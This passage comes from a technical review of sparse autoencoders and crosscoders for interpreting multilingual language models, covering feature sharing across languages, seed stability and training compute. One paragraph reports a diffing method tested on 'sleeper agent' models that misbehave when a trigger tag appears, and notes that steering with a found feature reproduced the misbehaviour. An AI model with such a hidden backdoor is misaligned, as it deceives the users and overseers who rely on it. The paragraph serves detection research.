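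| UN debates | 0.774 (L0 61) | 0.770 (L0 62) |

The losses are small, at most about 0.01 EV. On general English, EV fell from about 0.719 to between 0.712 and 0.715, depending on which of the paper's three tables is used. Those three values should be identical, so differences of 0.003 probably mean little.

On Russian text, about four features per token from the other two dictionaries also fired, and they made the reconstruction worse. The gain from the Russian dictionary therefore comes from features that suit Russian, not simply from having more features.

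But this is not a test of several languages, since two of the three dictionaries cover English text. Related languages could interfere with each other much more. Each residual dictionary learns to correct the full error of the English dictionary, without taking the others into account. Suppose the English dictionary misses a component $\mathbf{c}$ of the activation that occurs in several languages, and each of $n$ residual dictionaries supplies a fraction $r$ of it. The remaining error is

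$$(1 - nr)\,\mathbf{c}.$$

With $r = 0.7$, one dictionary leaves an error of $0.3\,\mathbf{c}$. Two dictionaries overshoot and leave $-0.4\,\mathbf{c}$, which is slightly worse than using one. Three leave $-1.1\,\mathbf{c}$, which is worse than no correction. Russian and Polish features may well fire on each other's text, and adding Czech and Ukrainian would raise $n$ further.

If each document is in one language, the easiest solution is to identify the language and switch on only that language's dictionary. Another is to train the dictionaries in sequence, so that the Polish one learns only what the English and Russian ones together miss. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) develop this sequential method in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* and point out that SAE Boost performs only one step of it. In their version, each dictionary also takes the remaining error as its input, so the dictionaries have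 to run one after another.

Gadgil and colleagues trained eight dictionaries in sequence on Gemma 2 2B. Together they had an explained variance of 0.995, compared with 0.948 for a single dictionary with the same total number of features. Their features were also more reproducible. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest match in other runs was 0.58 for the sequence and 0.27 for the single dictionary. All eight were trained on the same sample of the Pile, which is mostly English, so the result supports sequential training in general but is only weak evidence about adding languages.

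In one test, Gadgil and colleagues used a smaller model, Pythia-70M, and tried to identify the language of European Parliament documents from a single feature. Accuracy was 92.0% for the sequence and 94.2% for the wide dictionary, a difference within the margin of error. With two features, the sequence reached 96.3%. Gadgil and colleagues think that later dictionaries in a sequence learn narrower features, which work better in combination. A feature for Polish, for example, may be divided between several dictionaries.

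### Too little training

An undertrained residual dictionary can make the reconstruction of English text much worse. According to the main text of the SAE Boost paper, training on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced general EV by up to 31%, and the loss fell below 1% only after about 200 million. If the 31% is relative to the original score, like the other percentages in the paper, EV would have dropped from 0.719 to about 0.50, lower than after full fine-tuning on Russian. The caption of the accompanying figure, which covers the UN debates, gives the limit as 50 million tokens. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so 200 million is the safer figure.

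The harm is possible because training never includes English text. Leaving out the constant vector protects English only while the new features are inactive, and the loss does not penalise them for firing on English. They seem to become selective gradually, as a side effect of learning specific patterns in the new text. Koriagin and colleagues recommend tracking both scores, because a group that tracks only the EV on the new language could stop training before the features become selective.

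Some languages have fewer than 200 million tokens of text on the web, so it matters whether training can reuse the same text. Koriagin and colleagues don't say how often their training text repeated. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* suggests that repetition may be enough, since its estimate of 1,200 unique activations per feature comes to only 1.2 million for 1,024 features. A language with 10 million tokens could reach 200 million in 20 passes. But that estimate comes from dictionaries at least 16 times as wide and from tests that measured reconstruction, not harm to another language. Including a little English in the training text, with a target of zero for the residual dictionary, might address that harm more directly.

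### What the new features respond to

Koriagin and colleagues measured automated interpretability only for chemistry, using two tests. Detection measures how well a feature's description predicts which passages activate the feature, and fuzzing measures how well it identifies the activating words within a passage. The 1,024 chemistry features averaged 0.75 on detection and 0.68 on fuzzing. A random sample of 1,024 features from the general dictionary averaged 0.67 and 0.64.

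With that many features, the choice of sample can't explain the gap in detection. The gap might come from the test text, because they scored the chemistry features on chemistry text and the general features on educational web pages. Scoring both sets on the same chemistry text would have been fairer.

They also compared five chemistry features with their closest matches in the general dictionary. A feature about hydrogen seems to be new, since its closest match was about personal relationships. Another, for chemical and thermal stability, looks more like a refinement of its closest match, a general feature for durability. They chose these examples themselves. They give no such list for Russian, so someone would have to examine the Russian features to learn whether they stand for grammar, topics or fragments of Cyrillic words.

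### One concept in several residual dictionaries

Six of the seven languages have grammatical gender, and English has almost none. An English dictionary probably lacks a feature for feminine nouns, so the Russian, Polish, German, Dutch, Italian and Portuguese residual dictionaries may each have learned one. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that models use the same features for grammatical concepts across very different languages. If the model has one representation and the residual dictionaries have six, the training method caused the duplication.

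Koriagin and colleagues provide a hint of this in a map of the features' directions, made with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a plane. Russian and Polish features formed neighbouring clusters, as did Italian and Portuguese, and German and Dutch, while Japanese was on its own. They see this as a sign that the method captures relationships between languages, but it could equally mean that neighbouring dictionaries learned some of the same things. The map can't show which explanation is right, because t-SNE distorts distances and the languages still formed separate clusters.

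The seven residual dictionaries contain 7,168 features in total. If 30% of each one duplicates concepts found in all the others, a single residual dictionary trained on all seven languages could represent the same concepts with about 5,300 features. It would also avoid the overshooting problem, since its features would be trained together to correct the error. The paper doesn't include such a dictionary.

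It also doesn't include a dictionary trained from scratch on a multilingual mix. *Multilingual Steering by Design* has one, but no residual dictionary to compare it with. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries from scratch for English medical text, and these left less linearly predictable error than Gemma Scope did. That kind of error may contain unlearned features, so training from scratch may find some that a residual dictionary added to an old one would miss. O'Neill and colleagues didn't compare their dictionaries with residual ones either.

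Research on sharing a dictionary between models gives some reason to prefer joint training. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four small language models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. It retained 96.6% of the explained variance of four dedicated dictionaries. The activations of a shared feature also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of features matched after training separate dictionaries. Languages within one model should be easier to combine than different models, because they already use the same activation space. However, when Ognev and colleagues extended their frozen dictionary, they added new models rather than new languages.

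A jointly trained dictionary still has to be wide enough to learn features specific to each language. For *Inside Tiny Aya* (2026), Cohere Labs trained one with 16,384 features on a balanced sample of 61 languages, using activations from a small multilingual model. By the rule of thumb, a feature found in only one of those languages has to fire about once in 269 tokens of that language for the dictionary to learn it. A residual dictionary of 1,024 features for that language would lower the threshold to once in 1,024 tokens, but training one for each of the 61 languages would add more than 62,000 features.

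## Comparing features across languages and across dictionaries

With a dictionary trained on equal shares of 61 languages, researchers can count how many features belong to one language and how many are shared by all. Cohere Labs published such counts for Tiny Aya, a family of small models built for more than 70 languages. Four variants share one base model: Global is balanced, Fire is for South Asia, Earth is for Africa and West Asia, and Water is for East and Southeast Asia. The team trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on layer 28 of 36 for each variant and ran the dictionaries on about 1,000 sentences from FLORES-200, a benchmark with the same sentences in every language.

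In the Global dictionary, about 76% of the features were universal, meaning they fired across many writing systems. Another 6% fired mostly in one script and 1.4% mostly in one language, and the rest were mixed. The team checked some features by hand, including one for the Javanese relative pronoun *sing*, one for Nepali verb endings and one that fires on nearly all Thai text.

These percentages depend on the dictionary as well as the model. By the rule of thumb, a feature that fires equally often in all 61 languages has to fire on one token in 16,384 to get a place in the dictionary, while a feature found in a single language has to fire on one in 269 of that language's tokens. A wider dictionary would have room for more single-language features, so the universal share would probably fall even if the model stayed the same. The team adds that the finished dictionaries activate about 140 features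 per token, compared with 64 in training. Some features may count as universal only because they fire weakly in many languages.

The definition of a language-specific feature also varies between studies.

| Study | Languages | Minimum frequency | Concentration in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrylie and colleagues | 15 | 10% of that language's tokens | Less than half as often in any other language |
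| Cohere Labs | 61 | None given | 60% of the feature's firing, after a correction |
| Harrasse and colleagues (discussed below) | 5 | 3% of all tokens | Half of the text sequences in which it fires |

With five equal shares, 3% of all tokens is 15% of one language's tokens. A feature that fires on 12% of Hindi tokens and no others would count in the first two studies but not in the third. One that fires on only 1% of Hindi tokens would count only in the second. The studies' percentages therefore aren't directly comparable.

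### Irish and equal firing budgets

The number of active features per token varied widely between languages. In the Global dictionary, it averaged about 645 for Irish, 398 for Welsh, 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. Even without Irish and Welsh, the highest average (about 218, for Yoruba and Malagasy) was 2.4 times the lowest.

Tokenization doesn't explain the differences well. The languages that the tokenizer splits most finely had, if anything, slightly fewer active features per token (a rank correlation of −0.16). But counting features per character moves Gujarati from last place to the middle, with about 74, while most European languages have about 30 and Irish remains high at 223.

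These differences distort any count of language-specific features. At first, the team called a feature language-specific if at least 60% of its firing was in one language. By this rule, the Global dictionary had 941 language-specific features, of which 752 (80%) were Irish. Features fired so much more in Irish overall that one could easily reach 60% there.

The team then gave every language an equal firing budget. Let $q_{il}$ be the fraction of tokens in language $l$ on which feature $i$ fires. Adding this up over all features gives the average number of active features per token, $A_l = \sum_i q_{il}$. An equal budget amounts to dividing by $A_l$ before comparing languages:

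$$s_{il} = \frac{q_{il}/A_l}{\sum_k q_{ik}/A_k}$$

Suppose a feature fires on 30% of Irish tokens and on 0.25% of tokens in each of the other 60 languages. If every language has the same number of tokens, 67% of the feature's activations are on Irish tokens, so it counts as Irish under the first rule. If the other languages average 150 active features per token, the corrected Irish share is 32%.

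After the correction, 226 language-specific features remained. Irish still had 93 of them, and 40 of the 61 languages had one or none. The team therefore advises against relying on counts for single languages.

The correction assumes that the extra Irish firing is an artifact. If the model uses more features for Irish, dividing by $A_l$ removes some genuine Irish features from the count. An artifact could arise if Irish activations are unusually long vectors, which would push more features past their fixed thresholds. The team could check this by reporting activation length and reconstruction error for each language, but it reports only an overall EV of about 0.95.

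### Low activation in Hindi and Malayalam

In *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) compared how strongly features fire in different languages, using Gemma Scope dictionaries for all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. They took short English phrases on which a feature fired at 80% or more of its maximum and machine-translated them into nine languages. Average activation was lower in the five lower-resource languages (Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi) than in high-resource languages such as Chinese and Spanish, with a gap of 26% at layer 6 and 20% at layer 25. They interpret this gap as a sign that the model encodes the lower-resource languages more weakly.

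The dictionary could produce the same gap. Gemma Scope's training text was mostly English, so its features are fitted to how the model represents concepts in English. Suppose the model represents a concept with the same strength $a$ in English and Hindi, but along slightly different directions whose cosine similarity is 0.8. If the feature's encoder points along the English direction, its activation is

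$$a \ \text{ in English} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\,a \ \text{ in Hindi.}$$

The Hindi value is 20% lower although the model represents the concept equally strongly in both languages. If $0.8\,a$ is below the feature's threshold, the feature doesn't fire. The rest of the Hindi activation goes into the reconstruction error, or into a Hindi feature if the dictionary has one.

The study's measurements are consistent with this explanation. In the middle layers, the raw activations for English phrases and their translations had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in most languages, and mostly between 0.7 and 0.8 in Malayalam and Marathi. These activations are averages over whole phrases, not directions for single concepts, so the similarities show only that differences of this size are plausible.

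The choice of phrases adds to the problem. Each was selected because it strongly activated a feature in English, so almost any change to it would lower the activation. They were also fragments of about seven tokens, which are hard to translate without context. Sin and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may have affected the results, particularly in languages with less text.

Tiny Aya's dictionaries, by contrast, were trained on a balanced mix. Yoruba and Malagasy have little text on the web but had more active features per token than English, so scarce languages don't always have low activity. Hindi and Marathi still had only about 100 active features each, so the training mix may not be the whole explanation for Indian languages. This is only a loose comparison with the Gemma study, which used a different model and measured the strength of active features rather than their number.

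Low activation may also be an unreliable sign of poor performance. Cohere Labs compared the activity of Thai features with the quality of 30 answers in Thai and found almost no correlation (0.05). In one fluent Thai answer, the model described Ayutthaya, the former Thai capital, as an Indian television actress. With only 30 answers, the test can rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

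Sin and colleagues tried to close the gap by fine-tuning Gemma so that features fired about as strongly in other languages as in English. At layer 20, activation in Malayalam rose by 88%, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, rose by only 1.4 points, from 26.3% to 27.7%. Guessing among four answers would give about 25%. The small gain despite much stronger activation suggests that weak features were not the main reason for the poor score.

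Researchers could train a second dictionary on the same layer with more Hindi in the mix to find out whether the dictionary or the model causes the gap between Hindi and English activation. If Hindi activation rises relative to English, at least part of the gap came from the first dictionary.

### Four variants with four dictionaries

Cohere Labs also asked whether training a model for a region creates new features or changes how the model uses existing ones. After the correction for firing budgets, the counts for the four variants were very similar.

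| Variant | One language | One script | Universal | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 226 | 975 | 12,504 | 2,640 |
| Fire (South Asia) | 233 | 717 | 12,909 | 2,504 |
| Earth (Africa and West Asia) | 197 | 844 | 12,631 | 2,680 |
| Water (East and Southeast Asia) | 203 | 832 | 12,518 | 2,791 |

The similar totals fit the idea that regional training mostly reuses existing features, but they don't show that the features are the same. Global could have 226 language-specific features and Fire 233 with none in common. Each dictionary was trained from scratch, so feature indices don't correspond between them. The team therefore calls the result a hypothesis and plans a follow-up with a shared dictionary.

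A further problem with the Earth variant is that the dictionaries' training text lacked Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa and Zulu, six of the African languages that Earth is meant to serve. Shared features can still fire on Zulu text, but the dictionaries could not learn features found only in Zulu. If regional training created such features, these counts would not include them.

### A fixed mix for models trained on different text

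All four Tiny Aya dictionaries were at least trained on the same mix. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues also trained their dictionaries on one mix, to compare models whose own training text differed. They trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each model's text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally.

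They then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model. Each of its features is computed from the input to one layer's feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and helps predict the outputs of that network and the feed-forward networks in all later layers. They trained every transcoder on equal shares of the five languages, regardless of the model's own training data.

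If each transcoder had instead been trained on its model's language mix, the one for the 90% model would have had 36 times as much English as Arabic. A shortage of Arabic features could then have come from either the model or the transcoder. With a fixed mix, every transcoder is trained on the same text, so that text can't explain a difference between the models.

Harrasse and colleagues measured how multilingual a feature is by the entropy of its activity. If $p_l$ is the share of the sequences activating a feature that are in language $l$, the score is

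$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l .$$

A feature that fires in only one language scores 0, one that fires equally in two scores 0.43, and one that fires equally in all five scores 1. The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. The pattern was similar for all four mixes and for a model trained without any English, so English doesn't have to dominate for a model to develop shared features.

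But the fixed mix misrepresents each individual model. For the 90% model, Arabic goes from 2.5% of the model's training text to 20% of the transcoder's, while English falls from 90% to 20%. If the rule of thumb holds for transcoders, a feature found only in English has to fire 4.5 times as often in English text to be learned as it would under the model's own mix, while a feature found only in Arabic has to fire only an eighth as often in Arabic text. The transcoder therefore misses many of the rarer English features that the model relies on for most of its text. The scores can show how the models differ on balanced text, but not what share of a model's features is multilingual in ordinary use.

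One example suggests how a fixed mix can help to locate a problem in the model. The model trained on 90% English text failed to give the opposite of "men" in Arabic, and a group of features related to men and women didn't fire. The same group fired in most of the other languages, and it appeared in Arabic once English was down to 50% of the model's training text. Arabic made up a fifth of the transcoder's training text, so too little Arabic in that text is an unlikely cause. Adding the missing features' directions to the activations produced the right answer. However, the researchers tried a range of strengths and could also suppress competing features, so the intervention may have forced the answer instead of restoring the usual computation.

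The paper's figures for overlap between languages, including the rise from 77% to 84% mentioned in the first section, are much harder to interpret, and they are weaker evidence of sharing than the entropy scores. According to the appendix, a feature belongs to a language if at least half of the sequences in which it fires are in that language, and the overlap is the share of one language's features that also belong to another. But a feature can then belong to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences are in each, so the overlap should be close to zero. The calculation must have differed from the printed definition. In the 90% model, the figures also show more overlap between Chinese and Arabic (87%) than between French and German (78%), although one would expect the related languages, French and German, to overlap more.

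### How many features reappear with another seed

Even dictionaries trained on the same model and the same text don't learn the same set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets a dictionary's initial weights. They counted matches with the strict test that Ghosh and colleagues later adopted. Only 30% of features matched between dictionaries of 131,000 features on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, and 42% matched between dictionaries of 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

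Dictionaries trained on the same language with different seeds also differ, so a sound comparison between languages needs at least two dictionaries per language as a baseline. Suppose an English and a Swahili dictionary for the same model share 15% of their features, while two English dictionaries with different seeds share 42%. The change of language then accounts for at most 27 of the 85 percentage points without a match, because 58 would have had no match anyway.

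The baseline has to come from the same setup as the comparison, because overlap between dictionaries depends on how they are designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and in those with more active features per token, and more overlap after longer training. ReLU dictionaries overlapped more than TopK ones. The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, including one for articles and other common words in legal documents. So a clear description of a feature in a Swahili dictionary doesn't show that the feature would reappear in a second Swahili dictionary.

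Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature had a close match in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This is much higher than in the Llama experiment, but they used a small model and compared only decoder directions. Stable features, which reappeared almost every time, fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable features, which almost never reappeared.

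The unstable features also tended to respond to the form of words instead of their meaning. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Features specific to scarce languages may be less reproducible than English ones, because they are rare in most mixes and the tokenizer often splits words in those languages into fragments. However, neither study measured stability by language.

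Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in different dictionaries span much the same region of the activation space but divide it up differently, so an unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. This may be similar to how different pairs of directions can span the same plane. Comparing the regions that Swahili features span may therefore give more consistent results than comparing the features one by one.

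They also built more stable dictionaries by pooling features from several seeds, removing near-duplicates and keeping the features most likely to reappear. After a little more training, these dictionaries had nearly the usual EV. A group publishing a list of Swahili features could do the same, but would have to train several dictionaries first.

More data won't necessarily make dictionaries for different languages converge. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, a dictionary trained on a random part of the data approaches the one trained on all of it as the data grows. One condition is that both runs have the same objective, including how the data is weighted. English and Swahili dictionaries don't meet this condition, because changing the language mix changes the objective. Another condition is that the best solution is unique apart from the order of the features, and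 the seed experiments give reason to doubt that it is.

### Matching by direction or activity

Matching features by decoder direction takes little compute because it needs only the dictionaries' weights. It works if both dictionaries were trained on the same layer of the same model, as separate English and Swahili dictionaries would be. It might also work between the Tiny Aya variants, since they share a base model and fine-tuning often leaves the activation space largely intact. The natural first step would be to train a second Global dictionary with another seed and check whether the Fire dictionary matches the first Global dictionary much less well than the second one does.

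The number of matching features depends heavily on how strictly a match is defined. In the comparison where Ghosh and colleagues found only 2% strict matches, encoder and decoder directions agreed on the best partner for 67% of the features. Every feature has a best partner, even if that partner responds to something quite different, so the 67% is a poor measure of how many features are the same.

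Comparing feature directions doesn't work if the models were trained separately, because the dimensions of their activations don't correspond. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"*, propose training a separate language model and dictionary for each language and matching features whose activity is correlated, but they report no results. The features could be compared on translations of the same text, but their activity would probably have to be averaged over whole sentences because translations don't line up token by token.

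### One dictionary for two models

Crosscoders avoid the need to match features afterwards. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, train a single set of features on two models at once. Both models read the same token, and their activations $\mathbf{x}_A$ and $\mathbf{x}_B$ together determine how active each feature is:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_A\mathbf{x}_A + \mathbf{W}^{enc}_B\mathbf{x}_B + \mathbf{b}\right)$$

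Each model has its own decoder, so feature $i$ has one direction, $\mathbf{d}^A_i$, in the first model and another, $\mathbf{d}^B_i$, in the second. The lengths of these directions show where the feature matters. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) writes this as a ratio:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}^A_i\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{d}^A_i\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}^B_i\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature. A value near 1 means it belongs only to model A, and a value near 0 only to model B.

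Lindsey and colleagues applied a crosscoder with a million features to Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Only 4,000 to 5,000 features were specific to each model, and nearly all the shared ones had similar directions in both. Two separately trained dictionaries would probably have had far more unmatched features just from using different random seeds. The researchers describe the results as preliminary, and most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret.

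The way a crosscoder enforces sparsity can make a shared feature look specific to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces this to the penalty in the original design, which charges for the length of each decoder direction. A simplified case shows how it can happen. Suppose a feature fires with strength $f$, and the true length of its direction in one model is $b$. The crosscoder chooses the length $n$ that minimises

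$$f^2(b-n)^2 + \lambda f n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \max\left(0,\; b - \frac{\lambda}{2f}\right).$$

With $f = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, the penalty shrinks a direction of length 1 to 0.85 and removes one of length 0.1 entirely. The feature then appears to exist in only one model, although the other has a weak version of it. This would be a serious flaw in the planned Tiny Aya comparison, because a feature that regional training only strengthened could look new. In tests on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using BatchTopK instead of the penalty greatly reduced the problem.

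A comparison can also make features look shared when they aren't. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two models with different architectures. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared although their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The paper concludes that the method overestimates sharing between very different models. That may be right, but the low similarity is weak evidence for it, since separately trained models can represent the same concept with different directions. The Tiny Aya variants are easier to compare because they share a base model.

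A crosscoder is less suited to comparing two languages within one model. It needs pairs of activations for the same token, and an English sentence and its Swahili translation don't provide them. An ordinary dictionary trained on both languages already gives them a common set of features. A crosscoder also can't show how regional training changed a model's handling of a language such as Zulu if that language is missing from the crosscoder's training mix.

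### Fine-tuning in stages

A third way to keep features comparable is to fine-tune copies of one dictionary. Each feature keeps its number, so researchers can follow how its direction changes. Harrasse and colleagues did this for models fine-tuned on Arabic, Chinese or German, by training the original transcoder further on each new model's activations. The features changed most in the late layers. The paper doesn't specify the language mix of the text used to train the transcoders further. If it was mainly the new language, some of the change could have come from the text rather than from differences between the models.

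*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) separates the two effects by changing the text and the model in different stages. For Tiny Aya's Fire variant and Hindi, the four stages would be as follows.

| | Original mix | Mix with added Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Start | Text changed |
| Fire variant | Model changed | Both changed |

One copy of the dictionary reaches "both changed" through "text changed", and another reaches it through "model changed". The second step changes only the model for the first copy, whose text already includes the added Hindi, and only the text for the second copy, whose model has already changed. A feature that turns sharply in both of these second steps probably reflects something the Fire variant does with Hindi, since neither the new text nor the new model alone is enough to explain it.

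Bricken and colleagues tested the method on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a particular tag appears in the prompt. They used a dictionary with 256,000 features. In one test, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both second steps. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

But in a control with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, it flagged 17% of the equivalent features, so the new text was enough to produce many apparent discoveries. Steering with one of the features from the real sleeper agent made the model misbehave, whereas steering with the control's features did not. A comparison of languages would need a similar control and a test of whether the features affect the output.

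Starting dictionaries from a common point also introduces a bias. Drori's fine-tuned dictionaries kept almost the same features as the original, so two copies fine-tuned on English and Swahili might look alike mainly because neither had changed much. Paulo and Belrose raise a related concern about Gemma Scope, whose developers told them that every dictionary in the suite started from the same seed. This may have made features in neighbouring layers match better. Since different seeds make the languages seem to share less than they do, and a common start can make them seem to share more, a study that used both would give a range for how much they share.

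## What each strategy costs for one model and ten languages

The experiments so far compared dictionaries mainly by what they learn. Someone choosing between them also has a budget, so this section prices five strategies for the same job: dictionaries for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B that cover English, nine other languages and Python. The totals are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements. They rest on these assumptions:

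- The standard width is 32,768 features. Each dictionary of that width trains on 640 million presentations of 40 million unique activations, which is where reconstruction levelled off on English web text.
- One option has a width of 131,072. It trains on 1.28 billion presentations of 160 million unique activations, by the same criterion.
- Each residual dictionary has 1,024 features and trains on 200 million presentations, about the minimum that kept the harm to English below 1%. It draws on 10 million unique activations.
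- All eleven sources have enough text for this.
- An activation takes up 8 KiB, or 4,096 numbers of two bytes each.
- Nothing goes wrong. The totals leave out tuning, failed runs and repeat runs with other seeds.

### Operations per token

Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Each of Llama's 32 layers has about 218 million parameters. Counting from 0, an activation at layer 15 has passed through 16 of them, so producing it costs

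$$C_{\text{gen}} \approx 2 \times 16 \times 218\text{ million} \approx 7.0\text{ billion operations.}$$

The remaining layers don't have to run. The estimate leaves out the attention mechanism's comparisons between tokens, which add about 2% for passages of 1,024 tokens.

Training costs about six operations per parameter, two to compute the output and four to work out the corrections. A dictionary has an encoder and a decoder, each with one weight for every pair of a feature and an activation entry:

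$$C_{\text{SAE}} \approx 6 \times 2 \times 32{,}768 \times 4{,}096 \approx 1.6\text{ billion operations.}$$

Six operations per parameter is a slight overestimate. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) counts five for a linear autoencoder, which has the same two matrices but no sparsity. The count is lower because the encoder is the first layer, so training doesn't need to compute gradients for its input. Using five would lower the total to 1.3 billion operations. Code that skips inactive features could save much more, but the estimates below keep the factor of six.

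If each activation is used only once, running Llama takes over four times as much compute as training the dictionary. Llama takes the larger share until the dictionary's width reaches about 142,000, or 170,000 if training the dictionary takes five operations per parameter.

### Storing activations

Storing activations changes this balance, because Llama then runs only once per unique activation. With $U$ unique activations and $N$ presentations, the total is $U\,C_{\text{gen}} + N\,C_{\text{SAE}}$. Koriagin and colleagues give the saving over fresh activations as

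$$\frac{N\,(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{U\,C_{\text{gen}} + N\,C_{\text{SAE}}}.$$

For the standard dictionary, with 16 passes over 40 million activations, this comes to 4.2. Storage falls sixteenfold, but the computing power needed falls much less because every pass still trains the dictionary. The two computing loads are now equal at a width of about 8,900, so training is the larger one at 32,768. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running times.

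Several dictionaries can also share the stored activations. Training five standard dictionaries with different levels of sparsity would take about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations if they shared one store, compared with 27 × 10¹⁸ if each used newly generated activations.

Stored activations are especially useful for choosing a language mix. Storing 40 million activations from each of the eleven sources separately takes 3.3 TiB and 3.1 × 10¹⁸ operations. A group can then train a standard dictionary on proportional shares, equal shares or anything in between by drawing from the stores at different rates. Each additional mix requires only the training, about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations.

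Lieberum and colleagues stored activations on disk, having calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Zhengfu He and colleagues generated theirs during training because they estimated that storing them would require about 2 TB and a disk that reads 500 MB per second. Their method works on a single A100 GPU, but it has to run Llama again for each dictionary width. With replay, the standard dictionary needs only 305 GiB of storage, which fits on an ordinary disk, though the disk still has to be fast.

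### The five options

| Option | Features | Presentations | Unique activations | Storage | Operations to train (10¹⁸) | Operations per token in use (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proportional dictionary | 32,768 | 640 million | 40 million | 305 GiB | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| One upsampled dictionary | 32,768 | 640 million | 40 million | 305 GiB | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| One wider upsampled dictionary | 131,072 | 1.28 billion | 160 million | 1.2 TiB | 9.4 | 2.1 |
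| Eleven separate dictionaries | 360,448 | 7.04 billion | 440 million | 3.3 TiB | 14.4 | 0.5 for one, 5.9 for all |
| Base and eleven residual dictionaries | 44,032 | 2.84 billion | 150 million | 1.1 TiB | 3.4 | 0.6 with one residual, 0.7 with all |

The last column excludes the 7 billion operations needed to run Llama up to the layer. The last two options need at most 305 GiB at a time if the group trains the dictionaries one after another and deletes each store after using it.

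Upsampling itself requires no extra compute. With equal shares, each source supplies 3.6 million unique activations and 58 million presentations. A group might need more unique activations, because the 40 million figure comes from a single kind of text. Doubling that figure would raise total compute from 1.3 to 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The wider dictionary has four times as many features but takes seven times as much compute to train, because each presentation involves four times as many weights and a wider dictionary also needs more presentations. Eleven separate dictionaries take little compute for their total size because each token trains only one of them. A Swahili token trains only the 32,768 features of the Swahili dictionary, whereas in one joint dictionary every token would involve all 360,448 features. Even with only eight passes over 440 million activations, training the joint dictionary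 would take about 65 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than four times as many as training the eleven separate ones.

The compute for the residual option is harder to estimate, because the frozen base has to process every activation before the small dictionary can learn from the error. That step accounts for over 90% of the compute used to train each residual dictionary. Saving the errors alongside the activations would avoid repeating it and reduce the option's total from 3.4 × 10¹⁸ to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, but would require more storage. Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens for each residual dictionary. With that many tokens and no saved errors, the total would be about 8.5 × 10¹⁸, close to that of the wider dictionary. A group that starts from a downloaded base saves 1.3 × 10¹⁸, and if the base is mostly English, the English residual dictionary is probably unnecessary.

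All these budgets could be smaller if reconstruction were the only aim. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 64,000 features for Qwen3-8B, recovering 98.4% of the loss with 5 million tokens and 98.9% with 500 million. But the two runs would learn rather different features, as explained earlier.

### Comparison with real training runs

Each dictionary in *Multilingual Steering by Design* took about three hours to train on one H100, an Nvidia graphics processor. Training a Llama dictionary at layer 15, with the standard width and 123 million fresh activations, takes an estimated 1.06 × 10¹⁸ operations, which implies a speed of about 98 trillion per second. That is a tenth of the H100's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is plausible because the team trained the dictionaries in slower 32-bit arithmetic.

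At the same speed, the work would take about 4 hours for the standard dictionary, 10 for the base with its residual dictionaries, 27 for the wider dictionary and 41 for the eleven separate ones. These times could easily double, because dictionary training makes up 79% of the operations for the standard dictionary but only 19% in the real run. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, even double the longest time, 82 hours, would cost about $250.

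Lieberum and colleagues give a more precise figure for one training step. With 131,072 features and a batch of 4,096 activations, the step took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, at 50.8% of their rated speed. They don't name the model, but if the activations came from the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, counting six operations per parameter gives 46 milliseconds, and counting five gives 38. The close match at six mainly suggests that the team counted operations in the same way, because the 50.8% must itself come from such a count.

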